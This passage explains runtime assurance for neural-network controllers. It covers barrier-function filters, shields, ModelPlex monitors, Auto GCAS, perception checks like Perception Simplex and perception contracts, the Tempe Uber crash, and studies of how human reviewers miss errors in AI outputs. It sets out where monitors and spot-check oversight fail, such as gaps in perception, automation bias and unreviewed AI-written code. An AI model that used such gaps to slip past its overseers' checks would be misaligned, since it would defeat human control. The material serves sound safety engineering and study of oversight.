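The basic Simplex switch replaces the whole command, even when a slight change would be enough. A filter based on a *control barrier function* makes the smallest change that keeps the system in $R$. It uses a barrier function $B$ like the ones that certify controllers in advance. For the car, a suitable choice is

$$B = \frac{v^2}{2b} - d,$$

which is zero or negative exactly when the car is in $R$. The filter limits how fast $B$ may rise towards zero:

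$$\frac{dB}{dt} \le -kB.$$

When the car is far from the edge of $R$, $-B$ is large and the limit is loose. At the edge, $B$ is zero and may not rise at all. If the car's acceleration is $u$, then $B$ changes at a rate of $v + vu/b$, so the rule becomes

$$u \le b\left(\frac{-kB}{v} - 1\right).$$

If the network's command exceeds this limit, the filter reduces it to the limit. With several controls, such as steering and braking, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the safe command closest to the network's.

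The table shows what happens at 20 m/s when the network asks for its full acceleration of 2 m/s². Negative numbers mean braking.

| Gap | Simplex switch | Filter with $k = 10$ per second | Filter with $k = 1$ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 m | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 40 m | 2.0 | 2.0 | −4.0 |
| 35.5 m | −6.0 | 0.5 | −5.4 |
| 34.5 m | −6.0 | −2.5 | −5.7 |

With a large $k$, the filter overrides the network later but then has to tighten its limit quickly. A small $k$ gives passengers a smoother ride, but the filter starts braking much earlier.

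The rule assumes that the filter acts continuously. If it acts only every 0.1 seconds, an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² at 35.5 metres would leave the car about three millimetres outside $R$ at the next step, so a real filter needs a small margin. Finding $B$ is usually the hard part. It takes one line for a car on a straight road, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that the methods for finding such sets do not generally scale to complicated systems. The sets these methods do find can be much smaller than the true recoverable set, and then the filter intervenes too often.

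### Shields for learning systems

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it normally has to make mistakes. A *shield* blocks dangerous actions both during and after training. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues showed how to build a shield automatically from a safety rule and a simplified model with a finite number of states.

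Suppose a toy car moves along a row of squares towards a wall. At each step it can raise its speed by one square per step, keep it or lower it, and then it moves. The construction works backwards from crashes:

1. Remove every state in which the car has hit the wall.
2. Remove every state from which all three actions lead to a removed state. A car with no free squares ahead and a speed of three goes, because even after slowing to two it would crash.
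3. Repeat the second step until no more states disappear.

The remaining states form the recoverable set, and the shield allows only actions that lead to one of them. With three free squares ahead and a speed of two, the car may keep its speed or slow down, but the shield blocks it from speeding up.

This method is exact for the finite model and needs no handwritten fallback, because it computes the safe actions. But the number of states grows very quickly with the number of variables. An F-16 model with 16 variables would have $10^{16}$ states if each variable took only ten values. A network trained behind a shield may also never learn to avoid danger, so removing the shield after training could be disastrous.

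### Monitors that test the model itself

Every method so far relies on a model of how the machine moves. ModelPlex, by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, turns a proof about such a model into a monitor that checks whether the real machine's behavior still fits the model. It uses differential dynamic logic, as the NASA framework does, and proves each step in deriving the monitor's formula from the model. This reduces the risk that a programmer translates a correct proof into an incorrect check.

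The model allows the car's speed to rise by at most 0.2 m/s between checks. If the monitor measures a rise from 20.0 to 20.3 m/s, the car has accelerated at 3 m/s², perhaps because the road slopes down. The proof no longer applies, so the monitor triggers the fallback.

The monitor may detect a violation only after it has happened. If the car had started that interval at the 36-metre limit, it would now be 34 centimetres short of the distance it needs to stop. Designers can make the monitor more cautious by including a limited amount of disturbance in the model, but a larger disturbance can still cause a crash.

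### Evidence from real aircraft systems

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a monitored system for taxiing aircraft, built by the aerospace company Collins. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Conventional programs estimate the same distance from satellite navigation, edges and patterns in the camera image, and the aircraft's measured accelerations. The monitor uses the source with the highest confidence, predicts where the aircraft will go, and commands it to continue normally, slow down or halt.

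Stopping needlessly on a runway is itself a hazard, so slowing down is a useful intermediate step. It shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve. To provoke failures, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and tested it in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both cases. This shows that the design can catch a badly trained network, but Cofer gives no failure rates.

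Cofer also asks whether the monitor and the fallback can be simpler to verify than the network. For taxiing, they probably can, since satellite navigation can measure the aircraft's position without interpreting images. If the danger can only be measured with a neural network, the monitor has the same verification problem as the network it checks.

The best evidence from everyday operation comes from a system that monitors pilots, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffer, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

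In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By the early 2020s, its developers credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

A list of rescues is strong evidence that Auto GCAS works when it activates, but it doesn't show what share of dangerous dives the system catches. Auto GCAS also differs from the proofs in that it is meant to stay inactive during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a supporting system has failed. The pilot can turn it off too. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues write that this order was critical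 to the system's acceptance.

### What a fallback costs

The designers of Auto GCAS worried about needless interventions because one pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false pull-up. In a 1995 study, they had pilots dive towards the ground and begin an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to clear the ground. An alert pilot would have pulled up by then, so the system rarely interrupts one who is deliberately flying low.

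Interrupting the network reduces performance. In the braking example, the basic monitor brakes at 36 metres even if the network was about to brake anyway. A monitor that reads the network's command, which is fixed for the next 0.1 seconds, can wait until 35.3 metres if the command is to hold speed. Looking further ahead can instead make the system more conservative. In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a simulated drone kept further from the walls when it checked more of its upcoming waypoints for danger.

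Control can also switch abruptly between the network and the fallback. Suppose the gap has just fallen below 36 metres at 20 m/s, and the network keeps outputting full acceleration commands. The monitor brakes for a tenth of a second, which is enough for the car to pass the test again. The network then accelerates for a tenth of a second, and the monitor has to brake almost to a standstill. The car does not crash, but the ride is unpleasant, and the switching can wear out machinery. A common remedy is to keep the fallback in control until a stricter condition holds, such as the car having stopped, but this makes each intervention longer. A barrier-function filter avoids most of the jerking but takes more computation.

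When a machine has several monitors, their fallbacks can conflict. A robot in *SOTER on ROS* has separate monitors for collisions, the boundary of its area and its battery, and the programmers gave them priority in that order. If avoiding another robot keeps it away from its charger, it may run out of power. Fallbacks that are each correct alone can fail in combination, so a proof must cover them together. Hobbs and colleagues describe a combined system for fighter aircraft that looks for a manoeuvre to avoid both the ground and other aircraft, but they say this integration greatly increases cost and development time.

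The most serious limitation is that some systems have no safe state to fall back to. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback might be to fly in circles, which is safe only while the fuel lasts and other aircraft keep away. A spacecraft can sometimes coast in an orbit that keeps it clear of nearby spacecraft.

Switching off an insulin pump prevents a further overdose, but a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours. A fixed low dose can serve as a fallback for longer, but it could still be too much for someone who has exercised and not eaten. No dose is safe for every patient indefinitely, so the fallback can only give the patient or a doctor time to respond to an alarm.

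## When the check depends on perception

A runtime monitor with a valid proof can still let a car crash, because it acts on measurements, some of which may come from a neural network. Take the monitor that brakes when a car travelling at 20 metres per second comes within about 36 metres of an obstacle. If a camera network reports a gap of 60 metres when the true gap is 30, the monitor lets the car continue. If the network misses the obstacle, the monitor has no gap to compare with its limit. The proof is still correct in both cases, but it applies only when the measurements are accurate.

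Proving that the network detects every obstacle, or at least every pedestrian, would remedy this, but the proof requires a specification that nobody knows how to write.

### The missing specification

For a network $h$ that examines an image $x$, the requirement would be

$$\text{for every image } x:\quad x \text{ shows a pedestrian} \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) \text{ reports one}.$$

A verifier can calculate $h(x)$, but it has no definition of "shows a pedestrian" in terms of pixels. A program that decided this correctly for every image could replace the network. Labels settle the question only for the photographs that people have labelled.

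*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, explains that a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a property to prove. All three are difficult to provide for a self-driving car. Its networks are hard to model because they are large and change with retraining. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model that let other drivers do anything would produce many failures that could never happen on a real road. The property is difficult to state because the specification is missing.

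Seshia and his colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object. This is easy to write down, doesn't mention pixels, and works well in a simulator, which has an exact list of all the objects. *VERIFAI* (2019), a set of testing tools, takes this approach because its developers consider a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". A real road has no such list, so the car has to use its own sensors to check its distance. Engineers have four main ways of dealing with this.

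### Checking for solid objects with lidar

A car can avoid hitting an object without identifying it. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires only detecting anything solid in the car's way and not overestimating its distance by more than a set margin. The design adapts the Simplex architecture. The main software, with its neural networks, drives the car. A separate program finds obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, and compares them with the main software's list of objects. If an obstacle is missing from the list and the car could hit it, the program brakes.

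The lidar program contains no neural network. The sensor on the roof sends out a stack of beams at fixed angles. The program takes the points where one column of beams lands and treats the lowest one as road. Starting from that point, it calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. When the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it marks that point and every point above it as part of an obstacle.

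Suppose at least two beams hit a vertical obstacle on a flat road. The line from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle has slope $\alpha$, and the line from that first point to the second has a slope of 90 degrees. The slope therefore changes by $\alpha$ and then by $90 - \alpha$. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one of them is 45 degrees or more, and the program must detect the obstacle.

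An engineer can calculate how tall an obstacle has to be for this to happen. A beam that leaves a sensor at height $H$ and points $\xi$ degrees below the horizontal is at height $H - D\tan\xi$ after travelling a horizontal distance $D$. The researchers' earlier paper, *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), gives an analysis of this kind, with further conditions for single beams, sloping surfaces, hills, raised obstacles and measurement noise. For the lidar in Waymo's public driving data, the minimum height is below half a metre everywhere within the sensor's 75-metre range.

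The distance $D$ at which detection is certain, minus a safety margin, then gives a speed limit:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL,$$

where $a$ is the car's braking and $L$ is the longest delay before it brakes. The simulated car in the experiments brakes at 7.5 m/s², and its limit is 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). Working backwards, $D$ must be about 21 metres. The simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres, but its beams are so far apart that the program is certain to detect the back of an ordinary car only at much shorter distances. Bansal and colleagues assumed a delay of 10 milliseconds, although the worst delays they measured in the lidar program and its decision logic add up to 48. Using 48 lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s.

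The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away. It assumes that every beam that hits something solid returns, which is false for some very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces and in bad weather. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range by a factor of ten and dense fog by a factor of 100. The speed limit falls to about 12 m/s with a range of 10 metres, and there is no guarantee with a range of one metre because the beams don't reach the road.

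The researchers tested the lidar program on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's data, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison confirmed 7,402 detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the program had missed none. They attributed 153 of the mismatches to inaccurate labels, and in the other ten the program had split one vehicle into two. The result is encouraging, but applying the rule of three to all 7,565 obstacles would overstate the evidence because many are the same objects in successive frames. The count also excludes 5,194 obstacles that were too close for the roof sensor's lowest beam to reach the road in front of them.

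In 2,400 simulated runs, a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. When the researchers deleted the vehicle from the main software's list, the results below the speed limit matched those of a car that braked from the start. Above the limit, the car collided more often.

The design guards only against failures to detect obstacles. If a deer jumps into the road and the main software detects it, the lidar program does not intervene, even if the car then hits the deer. This is deliberate, since swerving could cause a worse crash, but it leaves errors in prediction and planning unchecked.

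### Proving safety within a limit on perception error

A *perception contract* limits how wrong a network's estimates may be. Suppose a camera network never overestimates the gap to an obstacle by more than 10%. The braking monitor needs a true gap of 36 metres, so it brakes whenever the estimate falls below 39.6 metres. The original proof then holds as long as the network stays within the 10% limit.

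Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the general definition. Let $R$ be a set of safe states and $M(x)$ the set of estimates that the contract allows when the true state is $x$. The contract has two conditions:

1. *Conformance:* in every state in $R$, and in all the weather and lighting that the contract covers, the network's estimate is in $M(x)$.
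2. *Correctness:* if the controller acts on any estimate in $M(x)$, the next state is also in $R$.

Researchers can prove correctness, which involves only the controller and the car's motion, but they can only check conformance against data because it is a claim about a network and real images. A measured error limit, which is easier to test but no easier to prove, has therefore replaced the missing specification.

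The car can't check conformance while driving either, because it doesn't know the true state. Miao and colleagues instead use the contract to work out which true states could have produced each estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. With a 10% limit, an estimate of 44 metres could come from a true gap of 40, so the controller would assume 40. In practice, they train a second network to produce the set of possible states, so this safeguard is also a learned component.

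The researchers tested the method on simulated cruise control with camera networks that detect vehicles and lane markings. Of 45 scenarios that had ended unsafely, the correction made 33 safe, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 failures to lapses in conformance. The method is clearly useful, but preventing about three-quarters of known failures is far less than "proved safe" suggests.

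Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a contract for a network that reads traffic lights. They aim to prove that a car stops within three seconds when the light is red. One part of the proof shows that the car stops whenever the network outputs "red". The other shows local robustness, meaning that the network still outputs "red" for images close to known pictures of a red light. On a real road, most images would probably differ too much from the known pictures for the proof to cover them, so the guard that the researchers propose for such inputs would intervene almost constantly.

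A contract can also use probabilities. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) record runs of a system, count how often the network makes errors of each size and put a confidence interval around each frequency. A program then calculates the highest probability of failure, $\beta$, that these intervals allow. For a new environment, they collect more data and calculate the probability, $1-\gamma$, that its error frequencies also lie within the intervals. They can then conclude, with confidence $1-\gamma$, that the system is safe in that environment with probability at least $1-\beta$.

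The method reliably distinguished familiar from changed conditions in two small case studies. One used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from images, but the controller received its true speed. The method checks a new environment before the system is used there, so it wouldn't give a warning if a car drove into a fog bank.

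Proofs about the whole closed loop also need a model of the camera, since each movement changes the next picture. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), geometric models of the image work well for runways and road lanes but poorly in less orderly scenes. A neural network can instead generate the picture for each position, but its errors enter the calculation at every step. *VISION-SLS* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in robot control. Learned controllers can handle camera images but are hard to certify, while methods that offer guarantees mostly suit simple systems or treat estimation and control as separate problems. Separating them rules out useful behaviour such as moving to get a better view.

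### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

All these limits on error apply only in certain conditions, so the car has to detect when those conditions no longer hold. Ordinary instruments can measure some of them, such as rain or darkness. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* recommends identifying the assumptions under which a system is safe, and choosing assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs. Seshia and his colleagues had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

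Because no instrument measures whether a scene is strange, the usual method is to score each image by how much it differs from the training images, often using the network's own internal values, and to raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers can set the rate of false alarms quite accurately, because they have plenty of ordinary images. If 0.1% of ordinary images score above the threshold, a system that checks ten images a second will raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, so engineers will probably want to raise the threshold or require several alarms in a row.

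A detector's rate of false accepts, the share of unfamiliar images it lets through, is hard to measure because nobody has a representative sample of unforeseen situations. A detector that catches 95% of the strange images in a test may do much worse on other kinds. Its mistakes also tend to persist, since an overturned lorry that looks like a bridge in one frame will probably look like a bridge in the next. The detector also checks only whether an image is unfamiliar, and a network can be right about a strange image or wrong about a familiar one.

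A related idea is to write formal rules about a network's internal values and check them while the system runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a new way to specify and monitor such systems, and calls writing specifications over learned representations an open challenge. Even a precise rule about these values would depend on how reliably the network computes them.

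### Driving rules that assume correct perception

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, covers what a car should do with correct information, not how it perceives its surroundings. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that each RSS rule consists of a condition and a proper response. The theorem to prove is that a car will not collide if it starts the proper response while the condition is true.

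For a car following another in the same lane, the condition is that the gap is larger than

$$v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

or larger than zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time, $a$ is the most it might accelerate in that time, $b$ is the braking it will certainly apply, and $b_f$ is the hardest the front car can brake. With a stationary front car and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, this is the same calculation that gave the braking monitor its 36 metres.

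Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the reaction time is half a second, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b$ is 6 and $b_f$ is 8. The rear car must stay 22 metres behind. If the front car is really travelling at 10 m/s and the network outputs 20, the correct distance is about 41 metres, but the rule still gives 22.

Researchers have formally proved several RSS rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) covers driving forwards and backwards and leaves sideways movement to future work, while *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) covers junctions. The proofs assume that the measurements and braking figures are right, so the whole perception system remains in the trusted base. A crash is still possible if another driver breaks the rules, though RSS can help to settle who was responsible.

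*Certified Control* (2021) aims to take perception out of the trusted base by requiring evidence for each action. The main software must give a small monitor a certificate, for instance a set of lidar points showing that the lane ahead is clear. The monitor then only has to check the points, which is much easier than interpreting the scene, though it still depends on the lidar being accurate.

### The Tempe crash

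In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away. The software's label for her changed between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time it changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had built in a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms.

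Bansal and colleagues include this crash among those that motivated Perception Simplex, but their design might not have prevented it. It brakes only for obstacles missing from the main software's list, and Uber's software had detected the woman. She was also crossing the road, and the design's guarantee does not cover obstacles that move into the car's path. A stricter lidar check would have had a better chance if it ignored the main software's conclusions and braked for anything solid that could enter the car's path before the car could stop. But it would also brake needlessly for many people waiting at the kerb.

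An RSS rule would have relied on the same faulty perception software to tell it how she was moving. A contract that limited only errors in position might never have been violated, because the car probably measured her position well and failed to predict where she was going. A detector of unfamiliar images might have reacted to a person pushing a bicycle far from a crossing, but nobody can say how likely that was. A much simpler monitor could have raised an alarm when an object's label kept changing, and her label had changed several times while the car still had room to stop.

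The car, a Volvo, also came with an emergency braking system that used its own camera and radar. Uber disabled that system whenever Uber's software was driving.

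## Human review of model outputs

The person in the driver's seat of the Uber test car in Tempe was supposed to watch the road and brake if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that she did not react in time because she had been looking at her phone during the trip. People are still the only possible checkers for much of what neural networks produce. Researchers have found that how often people miss errors depends heavily on how an organisation arranges the work.

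### When a person is the only checker

Whether some outputs are right is a matter of judgement. No program can calculate whether a summary treats both sides of a dispute fairly, or whether a faint shadow on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) justifies a biopsy. In other cases the specification leaves something out. A change to an online shop might pass every test but make the site faster by no longer saving customers' old orders. Automatic checks can still handle whatever someone has specified, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest.

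Like any detector, a reviewer has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, which are the $m$ and $f$ in the formula for the share of wrong outputs among accepted ones. To measure these rates, researchers need cases whose correct answers are known from another source, such as a biopsy or several years of follow-up.

### How often inspectors miss defects

The longest record of human inspection comes from factories. In 2012, Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed inspection research from the 1950s onwards. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) summarises that review and reports that error rates of 20% to 30% are common, that misses outnumber false alarms, and that there is no defect that every inspector finds. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, See, Drury and colleagues put the minimum error rate at about one in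 1,000, mainly for very simple accept-or-reject tasks. They also complain that engineers often design inspections assuming people will be 100% accurate.

*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* describes See's experiment with 82 working inspectors, who examined 140 precision parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. If 5% of a batch were defective, inspection at these rates would cut the defective share to 1.2%, but the factory would scrap more than a third of its good parts.

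*Signal detection theory* separates an inspector's ability from their caution. It assumes that each part arouses some degree of suspicion and that the inspector rejects everything above a threshold. If suspicion follows a normal distribution of the same width for good and defective parts, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(0.85) - \Phi^{-1}(0.35) \approx 1.036 + 0.385 \approx 1.42,$$

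where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An inspector with the same $d'$ who rejected only 5% of good parts would catch only 41% of defective ones. This is a rough calculation, because it pools many inspectors and kinds of defect. But it shows why telling people to reject fewer good parts, or to let fewer bad ones through, is not enough. Such instructions mostly move the threshold, while raising $d'$ takes training, better tools or more information about each part.

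Medical physicists do a similar job when they review a radiotherapy plan before treatment. Olga Gopan, Eric Ford and colleagues at the University of Washington put simulated errors, modelled on reported incidents, into mock patient charts and asked physicists to review them as usual. The physicists missed a substantial share of the errors, although their review is a standard safeguard. The researchers could count the misses because they had planted the errors themselves, whereas in ordinary work an error that everybody overlooks may never be recorded.

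### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task, their volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into a clinic's ordinary work, and radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% in a laboratory test where half the cases had cancer. Real screening is closer to the clinic condition, since *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers at three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America.

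People may miss rare targets because, when they seldom find anything, they raise their threshold for reporting a target or stop searching sooner. Inattention also seems to contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

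The effect reduces the benefit of a better model. Suppose people reviewing a model's outputs missed errors at the same rates as Wolfe's volunteers. If the model is wrong half the time, they miss 7% of its errors, and 350 wrong outputs in every 10,000 reach the user. If a better model is wrong 1% of the time, they miss 30% of its errors, and 30 in 10,000 reach the user. The better model makes 50 times fewer errors, but only about 12 times fewer reach the user. Nobody has established that these exact rates apply to reading text or code, but the effect has appeared in so many kinds of search that it would be surprising if it didn't also occur in reviewers of model outputs.

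Human inspection becomes ineffective in factories where only one item in a million is defective, according to See and colleagues. Such factories monitor the process for signs that defects are becoming more likely.

### Following a wrong suggestion

A person who reviews a model's output usually sees the model's answer first, and *automation bias* makes people accept it even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. All ten suggestions in a training set were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

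| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was bad. The table compares different mammograms, so harder cases could explain part of the gap.

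*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The product missed 14 of the cancers. On those cases, the readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers without AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second with AI.

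The readers coped better with the product's false alarms. On 14 healthy cases that it had marked as suspicious, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers suggest readers may dismiss a false mark, and recommend that vendors concentrate on reducing misses. But the readers always used AI in the second round. If they had become less inclined to recall women for further tests by then, they would have cleared more healthy cases and missed more cancers even without AI, so some of the fall in sensitivity may not be due to AI. The numbers are also small, and the AI was wrong in nearly half of the chosen cases, far more often than in a clinic.

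In a separate study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports. Other experiments have been more favourable to AI. In one, described in Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*, 12 radiologists read scans from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were more accurate overall with AI support.

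These results are compatible, because the effect of AI support depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 75% of cancers. With AI, she finds 90% of the cancers it marks and only 40% of those it misses. If it marks 90% of all cancers, she finds 85%. If it marks 60%, she finds 70%, which is fewer than she would find alone. The AI helps her find more cancers only if it marks more than 70% of them. An experiment that consists largely of the AI's mistakes can measure automation bias well, but a test on ordinary cases is needed to show whether patients benefit.

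### The MASAI mammography trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, give these results:

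| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that screening with AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers. Its claim of "fewer missed cancer cases" goes slightly beyond the evidence, because there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse, meaning that it led to no more than 20% more interval cancers. It met that target narrowly, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more.

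The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 76 more. If all 76 would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, interval cancers would have fallen by about 76, but they fell by 11. Many of the remaining cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. MASAI is still the best evidence in this field that people and a neural network can share a checking task safely, because it counted the harm from automation bias as well as the benefits.

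### When the pair beats its better half

MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. A stricter test is whether a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

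The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI improved on the people's results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people worsened its results by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

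Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a weak reviewer who can overrule a strong model may replace right answers with wrong ones. This may become more common as models overtake people at more tasks, unless reviewers have information that the model lacks. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they do not cover current models.

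Most of the experiments count all mistakes equally, so the comparison is a limited guide to safety. A reviewer who rejects ten good insulin doses and stops one fatal dose lowers average accuracy but may save a life.

### More output than people can read

Even a good reviewer can only check what they have time to read. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests (proposed code changes) a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

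The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout and handled the extra work mostly by approving changes without comment. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

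These percentages understate the growth in unreviewed changes because the total number of changes also tripled. If the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew to 3.1 times its original size, the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They warn that such measures miss many defects and long-term problems. The old reviews may have caught little, or the harm may not have appeared yet, and the data are not enough to tell which.

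This was one company with an unusually large AI budget, but there are signs of the same trend elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor. The clearest drop was among "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many AI agents at once. Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, though it fell only to 40% in repositories active throughout the period.

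### What spot checks can find

An organisation that cannot review every output may review a random sample. If reviewers read a share $s$ of all outputs and notice a share $d$ of the errors they read, the chance that they catch any particular error is $sd$. If they review 1% of outputs, this chance is at most 1%.

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a month, of which 100 contain unrelated dangerous mistakes. Reviewers who read 10,000 random answers a month and catch every mistake in them will find an average of one a month, and none in 37% of months. If they miss a fifth of the mistakes they read, they will find none in 45% of months. Either way, about 99 of the 100 mistakes reach users because they are in answers that nobody reviews.

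Spot checks work much better for a fault that keeps recurring. The chance of catching it at least once in $k$ occurrences is

$$1 - (1 - sd)^k.$$

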